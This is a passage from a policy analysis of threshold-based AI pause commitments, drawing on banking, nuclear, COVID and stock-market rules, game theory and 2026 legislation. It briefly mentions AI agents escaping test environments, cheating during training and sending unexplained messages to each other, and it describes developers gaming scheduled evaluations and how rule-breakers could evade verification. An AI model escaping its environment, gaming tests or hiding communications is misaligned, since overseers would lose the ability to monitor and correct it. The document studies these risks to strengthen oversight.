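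Regulators had put most of the failed banks on a watch list, a median of 631 days before failure, but often did little in response. Of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until the last 180 days. The law required regulators to act on capital, a late indicator, but let them choose how to respond to earlier ones. It also allowed for standards on management and asset quality. Regulators could demand a plan from a bank that missed these standards but didn't have to, and they had made limited use of that power. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by inspectors general, found that regulators had applied the capital rule properly, but that the rule's design and the speed of the downturn limited its effect.

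In 1991, GAO's *Bank Supervision* called for tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices. GAO repeated the advice in 2011, and again after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The two failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap for Improving Bank Oversight* notes that both banks had strong capital measures in 2022. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), regulators had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018, and Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew by 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, against a median of 33 percent for similar banks. By February 2026, 35 years after the 1991 recommendation, Congress had still not added triggers based on anything but capital. Writing a rule into law makes it harder for companies to weaken, but can also make known flaws slower to fix.

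On the AI ladder, the rating for security and incidents is the closest equivalent to bank capital, because both show trouble only after something has gone wrong. Cheating during training or unexplained messages between agents may appear earlier. If the rule requires a pause only after a break-in and lets managers decide how to respond to those earlier signs, it will repeat the banking law's mistake of tying mandatory action to a late signal.

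### Shrinking for the measurement date

Another banking rule shows how companies behave near a threshold. International standards require the banks whose failure would most damage the world's financial system to hold extra capital. Regulators combine measures such as size into a score and use it to assign each bank to a bucket, with higher buckets requiring more capital. The score uses year-end figures.

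Pliszka and Schlam (2025) found that these banks reduce the relevant activities at year-end about twice as much as other banks, then reverse the cuts early in the new year. The pattern is strongest among banks that are near a threshold or already face high requirements. In *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) attribute around half of the year-end fall in derivatives traded outside exchanges to the rule. That half equals 3 to 5 percent of global activity. They also found that banks expecting to land just below a threshold make especially sharp cuts.

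*GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, published by the Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, questions whether regulators have proved manipulation. Large banks differ from small ones, so a bigger year-end dip isn't conclusive by itself. The concentration near thresholds is harder to explain as ordinary seasonal business, which should not depend on how close a bank is to its next bucket. Regulators have proposed measuring the figures daily instead of quarterly.

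Institutions near a cut-point can also respond as the rule's makers intended. A bank that holds more capital all year is safer, but one that shrinks for a few days in December lowers its score without becoming safer. An AI developer could similarly disable a model's riskiest tools during a scheduled assessment and restore them a week later. Unannounced test dates, or checks on the model as customers use it, would make this much harder.

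### Nuclear reactors: counting as well as taking the worst

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rates each problem green for very low safety significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which took full effect in April 2000, plant owners report nearly two dozen performance indicators every quarter. The NRC validates these figures, adds its own inspectors' findings, and uses a table called the Action Matrix to assign each reactor to one of five columns.

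Reactors in Column 1 receive only routine inspections. Those in Columns 2 and 3 receive extra scrutiny from a regional office, and those in Columns 4 and 5 receive it from headquarters (Lochbaum, *Reactor Performance*, 2024). At the extreme, the NRC can order a plant to shut down (NRC, *2Q/2000 ROP Action Matrix Summary*, 2000).

A reactor's column depends on both the number and the seriousness of its problems. A single white rating puts a reactor in Column 2. In NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process*, one white indicator from 2016 puts the Salem 2 reactor in New Jersey in that column, while the neighbouring Salem 1 stays in Column 1. One yellow rating, or three whites in the same area of safety, leads to Column 3, and one red leads to Column 4. Three minor problems in one area can therefore count as much as one substantial problem, which couldn't happen if the column depended only on the worst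 rating.

This design limits the disruption from false alarms. Suppose a reactor has 20 independent indicators, each with a 1 percent chance of a false white in a given quarter. The chance of at least one false white is 18 percent, but that leads only to an extra inspection. The chance of three or more is about 0.1 percent, and lower if they must all fall in one area. An AI rule could likewise require either a 3 or several weaker warnings in one field before a pause.

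Green is the normal result, so a green rating may be only weak evidence that a reactor is sound. Suppose 5 percent of reactors have a serious underlying problem, and a particular indicator is green for 99 percent of sound reactors and 90 percent of troubled ones. A green reading lowers the chance of trouble only from 5 to 4.6 percent, while a white one raises it to 34 percent. Such an indicator is useful as an alarm but provides almost no reassurance. To judge how reassuring a long run of greens is, the regulator needs to know how often troubled plants also produce them. The same is true of an AI safety test that almost every model passes. The NRC's inspectors partly compensate by looking for problems that the indicators don't cover.

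The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC, has found both strengths and weaknesses in the system. Under the previous scheme, inspectors rated plants about every two years and put the worst on a watch list. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* points out that listing a plant led to little beyond observation, and that the Dresden plant in Illinois spent nearly eight of the scheme's last ten years on the list. The new process requires a specific response in each column, and a white indicator is meant to give warning before the risk rises.

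In its review of the first decade, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) still judged the process ineffective because reactors stayed in the worse columns for too long. Its example of success was the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where all three reactors nevertheless spent more than four years outside the top column. A long stay can mean that the regulator is insisting on a real repair or that its response is too weak to produce one. A tiered rule for AI should therefore set a deadline for progress at each level, after which the response becomes stricter.

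The NRC's manual for the process, NRC (2021), also has a section on departing from the Action Matrix, so staff who want a different response have a written procedure to follow.

### California's county tiers for COVID-19

California's Blueprint for a Safer Economy took effect on 30 August 2020. It assigned every county to a tier that determined which businesses and activities could open. Offices, for example, had to work remotely in the top two tiers and could open in the lower two. California Department of Public Health's *California's Color-Coded County Tier System* gives these cut-points:

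| Tier | New cases a day per 100,000 residents | Share of tests that were positive |
|---|---|---|
| Purple | More than 7 | More than 8% |
| Red | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8% |
| Orange | 1 to 3.9 | 2 to 4.9% |
| Yellow | Less than 1 | Less than 2% |

The state adjusted the case rate for the amount of testing. Otherwise, a county could have improved its rating by testing fewer people, or worsened it by testing more.

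It was easier for a county to move to a stricter tier than to a looser one. CalChamber's *State Releases Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2020), from the state's chamber of commerce, explains that a county had to meet both cut-points for two consecutive weeks to reach a looser tier, while a worse result on either could send it back. It also had to stay in each tier for at least three weeks. Mt. SAC's *Blueprint for a Safer Economy* (2020), a summary by a Californian college, adds that counties could loosen by only one tier at a time. A purple county therefore needed at least nine weeks to reach yellow, however quickly its cases fell.

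The rule was too slow when cases were rising. Each weekly rating used data from 8 to 14 days earlier, and a change of tier normally required two weeks of data. Counties then had three days to comply. Restrictions could therefore start about 24 days after a surge began. Cases that doubled every two weeks would more than triple in that time.

During the surge that winter, the state added what it called an emergency brake. According to CASBO's *Gov. Newsom Applies Emergency Brakes on State's Blueprint for Reopening*, from an association of school business officials, one week of data was now enough and counties had to comply the next day. Officials could also change tiers on any day and move a county by more than one tier. On the same assumptions, the delay would fall to about 15 days. This still didn't fully meet the need, and a separate stay-at-home order overrode the tiers in affected regions.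 When the order ended on 25 January 2021, counties returned to their tiers, as Arcadia Chamber of Commerce's *Regional Stay Home Order ended January 25, 2021* (2021) reports.

The state had already added an indicator on 6 October 2020. To loosen its restrictions, a county also had to show that infections in its most disadvantaged neighbourhoods were low enough or, if the county was small, that it was investing to reduce the gap. California Department of Public Health's *Blueprint For a Safer Economy* explains that the state did this because the disadvantaged neighbourhoods had 24 percent of its population but 40 percent of its cases. A county-wide average could look acceptable while infections in those neighbourhoods were high, and averaging across AI indicators causes the same problem.

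In March 2021, the state raised the purple cut-point from 7 to 10 cases per 100,000, so a county with nine cases per 100,000 could qualify for red without any fall in infections. The change resembles the weakening that Zhu found in AI frameworks, except that California tied it to a public milestone, two million vaccine doses in its hardest-hit communities, as YubaNet reported. Vaccination also gave a reason for the change, since the same number of cases should lead to fewer deaths once the most vulnerable people are protected. An AI rule could set similar conditions for loosening a cut-point, such as a safeguard that outside attackers have failed to break.

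Counties could also dispute their ratings. The California Department of Public Health's *COVID 19 County Tier Adjudication Request* allowed challenges going back up to four weeks, but a county had to show how a correction would affect its current tier or its progress towards the next one. The state decided each request, so a county could get a faulty reading corrected but could not move itself to a less restrictive tier.

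The tiers' effect on infections is difficult to measure. Restrictions tightened when cases were already high, and a surge may subside partly because people become more careful on their own. The state also changed the rule repeatedly before retiring it on 15 June 2021, and vaccination began partway through. Comparing counties just above and just below a threshold would give better evidence than comparing purple counties with yellow ones, but people travelled between counties, so restrictions in one could affect its neighbours.

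### China's four-day circuit breaker

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far, to give investors time to think. China introduced one on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, rose or fell by 5 percent from the previous close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7 percent move stopped trading for the day.

The index fell far enough to trigger both halts on 4 January, the first trading day. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, puts the first halt at 1.12 p.m. and the second at 1.33 p.m., about six minutes after trading resumed. It also puts the first halt on 7 January at 9.42 a.m. and the second about a minute after the market reopened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. By then, share prices had fallen 12 percent in Shanghai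 and 15 percent in Shenzhen since the end of December, according to the Bank of Finland's *BOFIT Weekly Review 1/2016*.

One explanation is the magnet effect, the theory that a threshold makes the event it is meant to prevent more likely. Investors who expect trading to stop sell while they can, and their selling pushes prices to the threshold. Jian and colleagues tested this with second-by-second data on contracts that track the indexes. As the market approached a halt, the chance of a further fall and the ordinary level of volatility stayed about the same. But sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, and demand for trades rose without a matching rise in offers to take the other side. The link with jumps did not appear in a comparison period without the rule.

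This supports a limited version of the theory. The evidence covers only four trading days under the rule, two of which had halts, and earlier studies of circuit breakers elsewhere had mixed results. Investors also had another reason to sell, because a ban on sales by major shareholders was due to expire on 8 January. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2016) reported predictions that investors might sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. The regulator denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

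The design had weaknesses whatever caused the fall. Analysts told Fortune that the two thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of about 2 percent would close the market for the day, which gave investors a strong reason to sell as soon as the first halt ended. That halt also ended automatically after 15 minutes, whether or not anything had changed.

AI cut-points could also be too close together. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every six months. If one cut-point is 40 percent above another, a developer's models would pass from the lower to the higher in about three months, which may be too little time to build the safeguards the lower one requires. Cut-points a factor of four apart would leave a year. A developer that expects to fail next month's test might also rush to release its model this month, so the rule should forbid any wider release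 while a test is due or its result is pending.

### What carries over to AI

Prompt corrective action failed in its main purpose, but GAO could find out why because it had 295 bank failures in less than five years to study. With that many failures, the 95 percent interval for the rule's catch rate runs from about 88 to 94 percent. If an AI gate caught all three of the catastrophes it faced, the interval would run from 29 to 100 percent, and nobody should wait for enough AI catastrophes to narrow it.

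Smaller events might serve as a substitute. AI agents have left their test environments often enough for researchers to check which indicators moved beforehand and how much warning they gave. This would be most useful for the ratings on security and misbehaviour, and less so for biological weapons. Even for hacking, it is unclear whether the signs that precede a minor escape also precede a disaster.

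Banks and reactors also change more slowly than AI models. A reactor is largely the same machine from one quarter to the next, so years of ratings form a record of its behavior. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, and the new one can have abilities the old one lacked. A good record for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor, although the developer's record of securing its systems and reporting incidents should remain relevant.

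In all four cases, a public authority set the thresholds and could enforce the result. The authorities still relied heavily on figures from the organisations they regulated. Banks file their own quarterly reports and plant owners compile their own indicators, but examiners and inspectors have the right to check them on site. METR had no comparable right when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside body could take over deciding whether an AI developer had crossed a threshold without running every test itself, if it could inspect the developer's records and repeat any test it doubted.

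Giving a gate legal force helps only where the law requires regulators to act. US regulators had ample power over Silicon Valley Bank, but the capital rule didn't oblige them to use it while the bank's capital ratios stayed strong.

A missed danger also does more harm in AI than in banking. Bank failures left the deposit insurance fund $20.9 billion below zero at the end of 2009, but depositors still got their insured money. No fund could reverse the release of a dangerous pathogen or recall a model's weights after a theft. AI gates therefore need to close earlier and on weaker evidence than the banking rule did, even if that means more false alarms.

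## Arguments over binding oneself in advance while rivals compete

The US capital rule applies to every insured bank, so a bank that obeys it doesn't lose business to one that opted out. AI developers mostly write their own gates, so when a gate requires a pause, the company has to stop deployment while its rivals continue. That gives it a strong reason to break its commitment, even if it made it sincerely.

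### How a promise loses its appeal

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that has failed a gate, and each must decide whether to pause or continue. The illustrative figures below give the value of each outcome, first to A and then to B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Companies A and B both prefer a joint pause, worth 3 to each, to a race, worth 1 to each. But if B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing instead of 3. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both companies race even though they would prefer a joint pause.

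A year before the models exist, both companies can honestly promise to pause, because the promise requires no sacrifice yet. Once the gate closes, keeping the promise means giving up an immediate gain. A penalty worth more than 1 for breaking the promise would make pausing the better choice in every case. At the moment, the companies' other commitments make pausing less attractive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with such large bills loses more by pausing.

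The companies will face many gates, though, and one that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later. Suppose B responds to a broken promise by never pausing again, and A values each round at d times the one before. Pausing is better for A if

3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + d / (1 − d)

which holds whenever d is at least one third. Most companies would meet that condition. If getting ahead once were worth 10 instead of 4, perhaps because a better model helps to build its successor, d would have to be at least 78 percent. The speed of detection matters too. With d at 90 percent, cheating for a gain of 4 pays only if it goes unnoticed for at least eleven rounds, but for a gain of 10, three rounds are enough.

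These figures leave out the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each company's payoff by 20, and its probability is 10 percent if one company continues and 14 percent if both do. Continuing alone is now worth 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than a joint pause. If B continues, however, A gets −2 by pausing and −1.8 by continuing. Each company then wants to do whatever the other does, so proof that its rival has paused matters more than the threat of a fine. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has taken roughly this position. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* reports that Hassabis said at Davos in early 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed.

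Rivals can respond only to a pause they know about. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed its February rollback of training and its April freeze only in August, so neither could have reassured a competitor at the time.

### Fixing the trigger in advance

Karnofsky argued for if-then commitments partly on the grounds that people who disagree about AI can sign the same commitment. A conditional pause has drawn broader support than an unconditional one ever has. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that leading developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

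Supporters of fixed triggers give several other reasons for preferring them to an immediate halt. A company finds it easier to give up revenue it might earn one day than a product it already sells. Fixed triggers don't restrict harmless models, so anyone who doubts that AI will become dangerous loses little by agreeing to them. Stopping later gives safety researchers more capable models to study, and by then clearer evidence of danger may have persuaded governments to support a longer pause. If most companies adopt similar gates voluntarily, a government can make the practice law and apply it to the few that refused.

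Supporters also argue that people who want a pause presumably know what should end it and can write that condition into the gate. Someone with no such condition in mind is asking for a permanent stop, a different proposal that is much harder to get accepted.

These promises are easy to sign while their cost lies in the future, but they become harder to keep as models approach the trigger and a pause would mean giving up current revenue. Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause in February 2026, before it had reached the higher safety levels. A company can also weaken a gate by reorganising the staff who operate it. Bilge (2026), who writes for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, relays a *Financial Times* report in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*. According to the report, OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached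 dangerous thresholds. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical less than two weeks later, but the framework's readers could no longer be sure who was doing the rating.

Critics also object that demanding concrete triggers steers everyone towards what they can already measure. Developers can test whether a model could carry out a cyberattack if it tried, but nobody has a comparably reliable test of whether a very capable model would try to harm people on its own initiative. A gate that tests only what a model can do may give the public and the company's own staff more confidence than the evidence supports. To be honest about this limit, the company would list the second test as missing and commit to stopping at that level until someone develops it.

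### Deciding case by case

The alternative to a fixed trigger is to judge each system on its own safety case. The developer must consider every plausible way the system could do serious harm, including by deceiving people or escaping from its test environment. The events of 2026 give this approach some support, because most of the trouble came from behaviour that no company had written a threshold for.

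A safety case also shifts the burden of proof, because a model cannot proceed until someone has shown that it is acceptable, whereas under a threshold rule it passes unless a test finds something wrong. OpenAI's September 2026 outline would apply this requirement before training of a frontier model begins. Starting that early would matter most for models that a company never intends to release.

However, the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. A long argument can also be much less certain than it looks. If a case depends on four independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 81 percent, even though each one looks solid when a reviewer checks it alone. Unless someone sets the standard of proof beforehand, the approvers can decide how much evidence is enough after they have seen how much there is.

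Case-by-case judgement is the weakest option for the commitment problem, because a company that reserves its decision has promised its rivals nothing, and they can't tell whether its approvals are sincere or merely convenient. It would help to combine judgement with a fixed trigger. The trigger could determine when a developer must produce a safety case, and the rule could require the developer to pause by default until an outside body accepts that case. Judgement would then be needed only to decide whether to depart from the default.

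### Stopping without waiting for a trigger

Some people think it is reckless to wait for an indicator at all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, holds that building smarter-than-human AI this decade would lead to "an unprecedented catastrophe". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) says its researchers would not be comfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

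The miss rate of gates supports their worry if a single miss would be irreversible. The five-indicator gate described earlier catches 96.9 percent of dangerous systems under favourable assumptions, but across 20 dangerous systems it would still have a 47 percent chance of missing at least one. Accepting some missed dangers in exchange for fewer false pauses makes no sense if recovery from even one miss is impossible.

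Scher and colleagues at MIRI have proposed an international agreement on this basis, and *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out a regime built on it. States would ban training runs above a set amount of computing power. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chip production, and fit hardware that verifies what the chips are doing. They would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, but people could keep using existing models.

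In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a different method, the "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training. The older chips would gradually go out of service. Two of the researchers suggested in an interview with Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years.

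Three of the authors, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, argue that a pause is feasible in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint published in English. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on a single German firm for their mirrors. Cheating would also be hard to hide because it would have to be done on a huge scale. One author told Nautilus that OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train Astra. Going well beyond Astra would require running several times as many chips while convincing inspectors that the chips were doing something else.

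The plan admittedly requires a thorough census of existing chips, and the analysis covers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause. Verification is the weakest part. During the transition, inspectors would have to confirm that older chips were running existing models and not training new ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three measures, at least one of which such verification would need to slow training substantially with today's methods: accounting for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation, wiping their memory every few minutes, or recomputing their outputs closely enough to leave less than 0.01 percent of capacity for hidden data. Its author knew of no prototype that reached any of these levels.

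Limiting computing power also doesn't stop progress by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would continue to improve models under a fixed cap. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after ten years a training run at the cap would achieve what today takes about 1,000 times as much computing power. This explains why MIRI's proposal covers research as well as chips, though inspectors would find research much harder to detect than data centres.

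An immediate halt avoids the commitment problem among companies, since governments would impose it on all of them. But governments would face the same problem with one another, and the stakes would be higher. They would also have to give up something valuable now, whereas under a fixed trigger they would give it up only if the danger appeared.

### Carrying on

Opponents of any pause argue that if a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careless one eventually leads the field, and the world loses the benefit of the first company's caution without avoiding the danger. President Trump has applied the argument to countries. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, an opinion piece hostile to him, quotes him as saying in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". His vice president, JD Vance, described companies' requests for regulation as a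 Trojan horse. Opponents also warn that chips and ideas would accumulate during a pause, so progress could surge afterwards and leave less time to adapt.

The strength of this argument depends on how quickly rivals would catch up. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival and estimates that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because the rival would have less to copy. Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and from methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United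 States so closely.

If a rival needs a year to catch up and closes the gap steadily, the leader would lose about a quarter of its lead by pausing for three months. By the same calculation, OpenAI would have lost about 3 percent during its eleven-day training pause in September. Holding back finished models may reduce the lead even less, because it also delays when followers can start learning from them. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate alone without losing its lead. These are rough estimates of something nobody has tried, and they assume that the leader's secrets don't leak during the pause. Still, they suggest that competition with China is a good argument against a ten-year halt by one country but a poor one against the pauses of days or weeks that a gate would usually cause.

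Continuing without a pause also poses national security risks. The Common Dreams piece cites a 2025 argument by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that a state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke its rivals to sabotage it, perhaps by attacking its data centres.

The argument about careless rivals is stronger between companies in the same country, whose leading models are often closer together than those of the two countries. But a common rule is also easiest to impose within one country. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation for this kind of restraint, but still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms.

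A government could also slow companies without stopping them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* treats a mandatory pause as a stopgap, during which companies might have to spend all their computing power on serving customers. In one of its longer-term options, companies would have to devote at least 70 percent of their computing power to customers and 25 percent to published safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for building better models. In another, they could do AI research only with models at least nine months old. These limits are easier to sustain than a full stop because companies give up less by obeying them, but the limits restrict safe and dangerous models alike.

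### Pausing together

Alaga and Schuett designed their scheme so that a company whose model fails a test doesn't have to stop alone. It has five steps:

1. Testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, pauses work on similar models, restricts access to similar ones already in use, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause the same kinds of work.
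4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the developers reach agreed safety thresholds.

This prevents a rival from taking the lead when one company pauses. It also gives a developer less reason to hide a bad result. Compliance could rest on public pressure, an agreement between the companies, contracts with an auditor who tests all their models, or law. Under the first two arrangements, each company still has to trust the others to report their failures. A shared auditor would find the failures directly and could notify everyone at once.

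Under this scheme, false alarms would pause each company more often, because one company's alarm stops all of them. If five companies each ran a gate with a false-alarm rate of 22.6 percent, as in the earlier example, the industry would have a 72 percent chance of at least one false alarm in each round of tests. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold that rarely causes a pause, but they don't propose one. They also don't say how alike two models must be to count as similar. A company whose models were just different enough to be exempt could keep working and catch up while the leaders waited.

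*The Law of Stop* identifies antitrust law as the biggest legal obstacle to a joint pause. Competition authorities are very suspicious of agreements between rivals to limit output or delay products, because these normally lead to higher prices and worse goods. A joint pause looks much the same from outside, and companies could use one as cover for a cartel. Routing notices through an auditor or regulator would reduce direct contact between competitors, which might ease the concern. A legal duty to pause, or an explicit exemption whose use a public body monitors, would give companies more certainty. The paper quotes Anthropic's call in August 2026 for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

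### Outsiders who can see inside

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first. Its evaluators would have permanent access comparable to that of employees. Sam Altman agreed within an hour and promised OpenAI would do the same. A few days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned, warning that the companies were gambling with people's lives.

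Amodei began with the step that doesn't require anyone else's consent. According to *Who Can Say No?*, he thinks the need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that more ambitious global agreements are unlikely. Embedded auditors have wider support. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) reports that more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at both companies, recommended them in a paper on AI that automates its own development.

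Embedded evaluators are useful to a gate mainly because they can detect violations quickly. In the repeated game, a company gains from cheating only if the cheating stays hidden long enough, and an evaluator who sees the training logs every day could notice a broken pause within days. But access doesn't give evaluators the power to stop anything, so their contracts should at least let them tell rivals or a regulator whether the company is keeping its pause.

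A common standards body would address a different weakness, the lack of shared thresholds. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) describes a proposal by Hassabis, endorsed by other AI leaders, for such a body to test frontier models across the industry. It could give every company the same thresholds and test harness, so none would lose business by applying a stricter test than its rivals. Siegler notes that the companies had no formal agreement to pause or slow down as of August 2026. If the body only tested models and published the results, someone else would still have to enforce them.

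### Leaving time to respond

Between countries, a gate has to hold even when one side cheats. Breakout time is the time that a rule-breaker would need to get from the permitted level of capability to a dangerous one. The agreement is safe only if

breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

*AI breakout time* points out that current models already help to build their successors, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous capability takes less time than going from 60 to 80. Suppose the last stretch takes six months, the one before it takes nine, and other countries need four months to detect a breach and five to respond. They would then be three months too late if the pause began at 80 percent, but would have six months to spare if it began at 60 percent. This counts against the argument for fixed triggers that waiting longer gives safety researchers better models to work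 with, because waiting also leaves cheats a shorter distance to cover.

Breakout time also shrinks during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Even if both comply, their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret advance would take less and less time. If each country's computing power doubled every year, a secret run that took twelve months at the start of the pause would take about eleven days after five years, using the same share of the chips. Such an agreement therefore needs either inspections that get faster each year or a limit on new chips, which the hardwired pause would provide.

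Inspection on this scale has a precedent, cited in *Who Can Say No?*. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Finke describes a more drastic safeguard from the literature, in which each signatory holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding it. The response would be almost immediate, but any one signatory could also stop everyone's work for reasons unrelated to safety.

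### What the law requires when a risk is unacceptable

A law can change the payoffs directly because it also applies to rivals, and violators can be fined. By December 2026, the main rules covered much of what a gate needs, but only one included a commitment to stop.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a developer must do if it finds the risk unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | In use since August 2025; companies choose whether to sign | Not proceed until the risk is acceptable |
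| California, Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | Follow its own published framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Follow its own framework and file a disclosure statement |
| Illinois, Senate Bill 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 | Follow its own framework, subject to yearly audits |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Nothing that anyone can enforce |

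Signatories to the European code commit to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its systemic (large-scale) risks to be acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or soon won't be, the company must act before it proceeds. It may have to withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, add safeguards, and then reassess the risks. This is close to a full gate with an exit condition, but the company judges the risks itself, using criteria from its own framework. The EU's AI Act, which underlies the code, lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

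California requires large developers to publish a framework, explain how they use risk assessments in deciding whether to deploy a model, and follow the framework. The law sets no level of risk at which they must stop, so only a company that has promised to pause can face a fine for not pausing. The state's previous attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model and its training. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

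New York narrowed its law in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An amendment published by the New York State Senate replaced the article containing that ban. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* lists duties covering frameworks, reports on models, registration and the reporting of incidents within 72 or, in some cases, 24 hours, but no such ban. The nearest thing to a gate is in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), which forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. A company meets this requirement by filing the statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

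LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises Illinois's requirements for developers to assess risks, publish a framework, report incidents and submit to audits, and lists no duty to stop. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the yearly independent audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, and that neither California nor New York requires such audits. An auditor could establish whether a company obeyed its own gate, but a company that had set no gate could not fail that check.

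The fines are small next to the gains from continuing deployment. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law's extra duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and far less for the leading companies. Competitors and members of the public can't sue to enforce the New York and Illinois laws, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so enforcement depends on how closely the states' attorneys general watch for violations.

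*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a fair reason to let companies choose their own indicators, but a weaker one for letting them choose whether to have a gate. A legislature could require every framework to contain a stopping point and an exit condition without specifying the tests.

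The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the least force of the five. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It does not require companies to pause, and a company that ignored it would break no law. In terms of the payoff table, the accord might help companies observe one another, but it adds no penalty.

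Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). The Trump administration has tried to override state laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The original version of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

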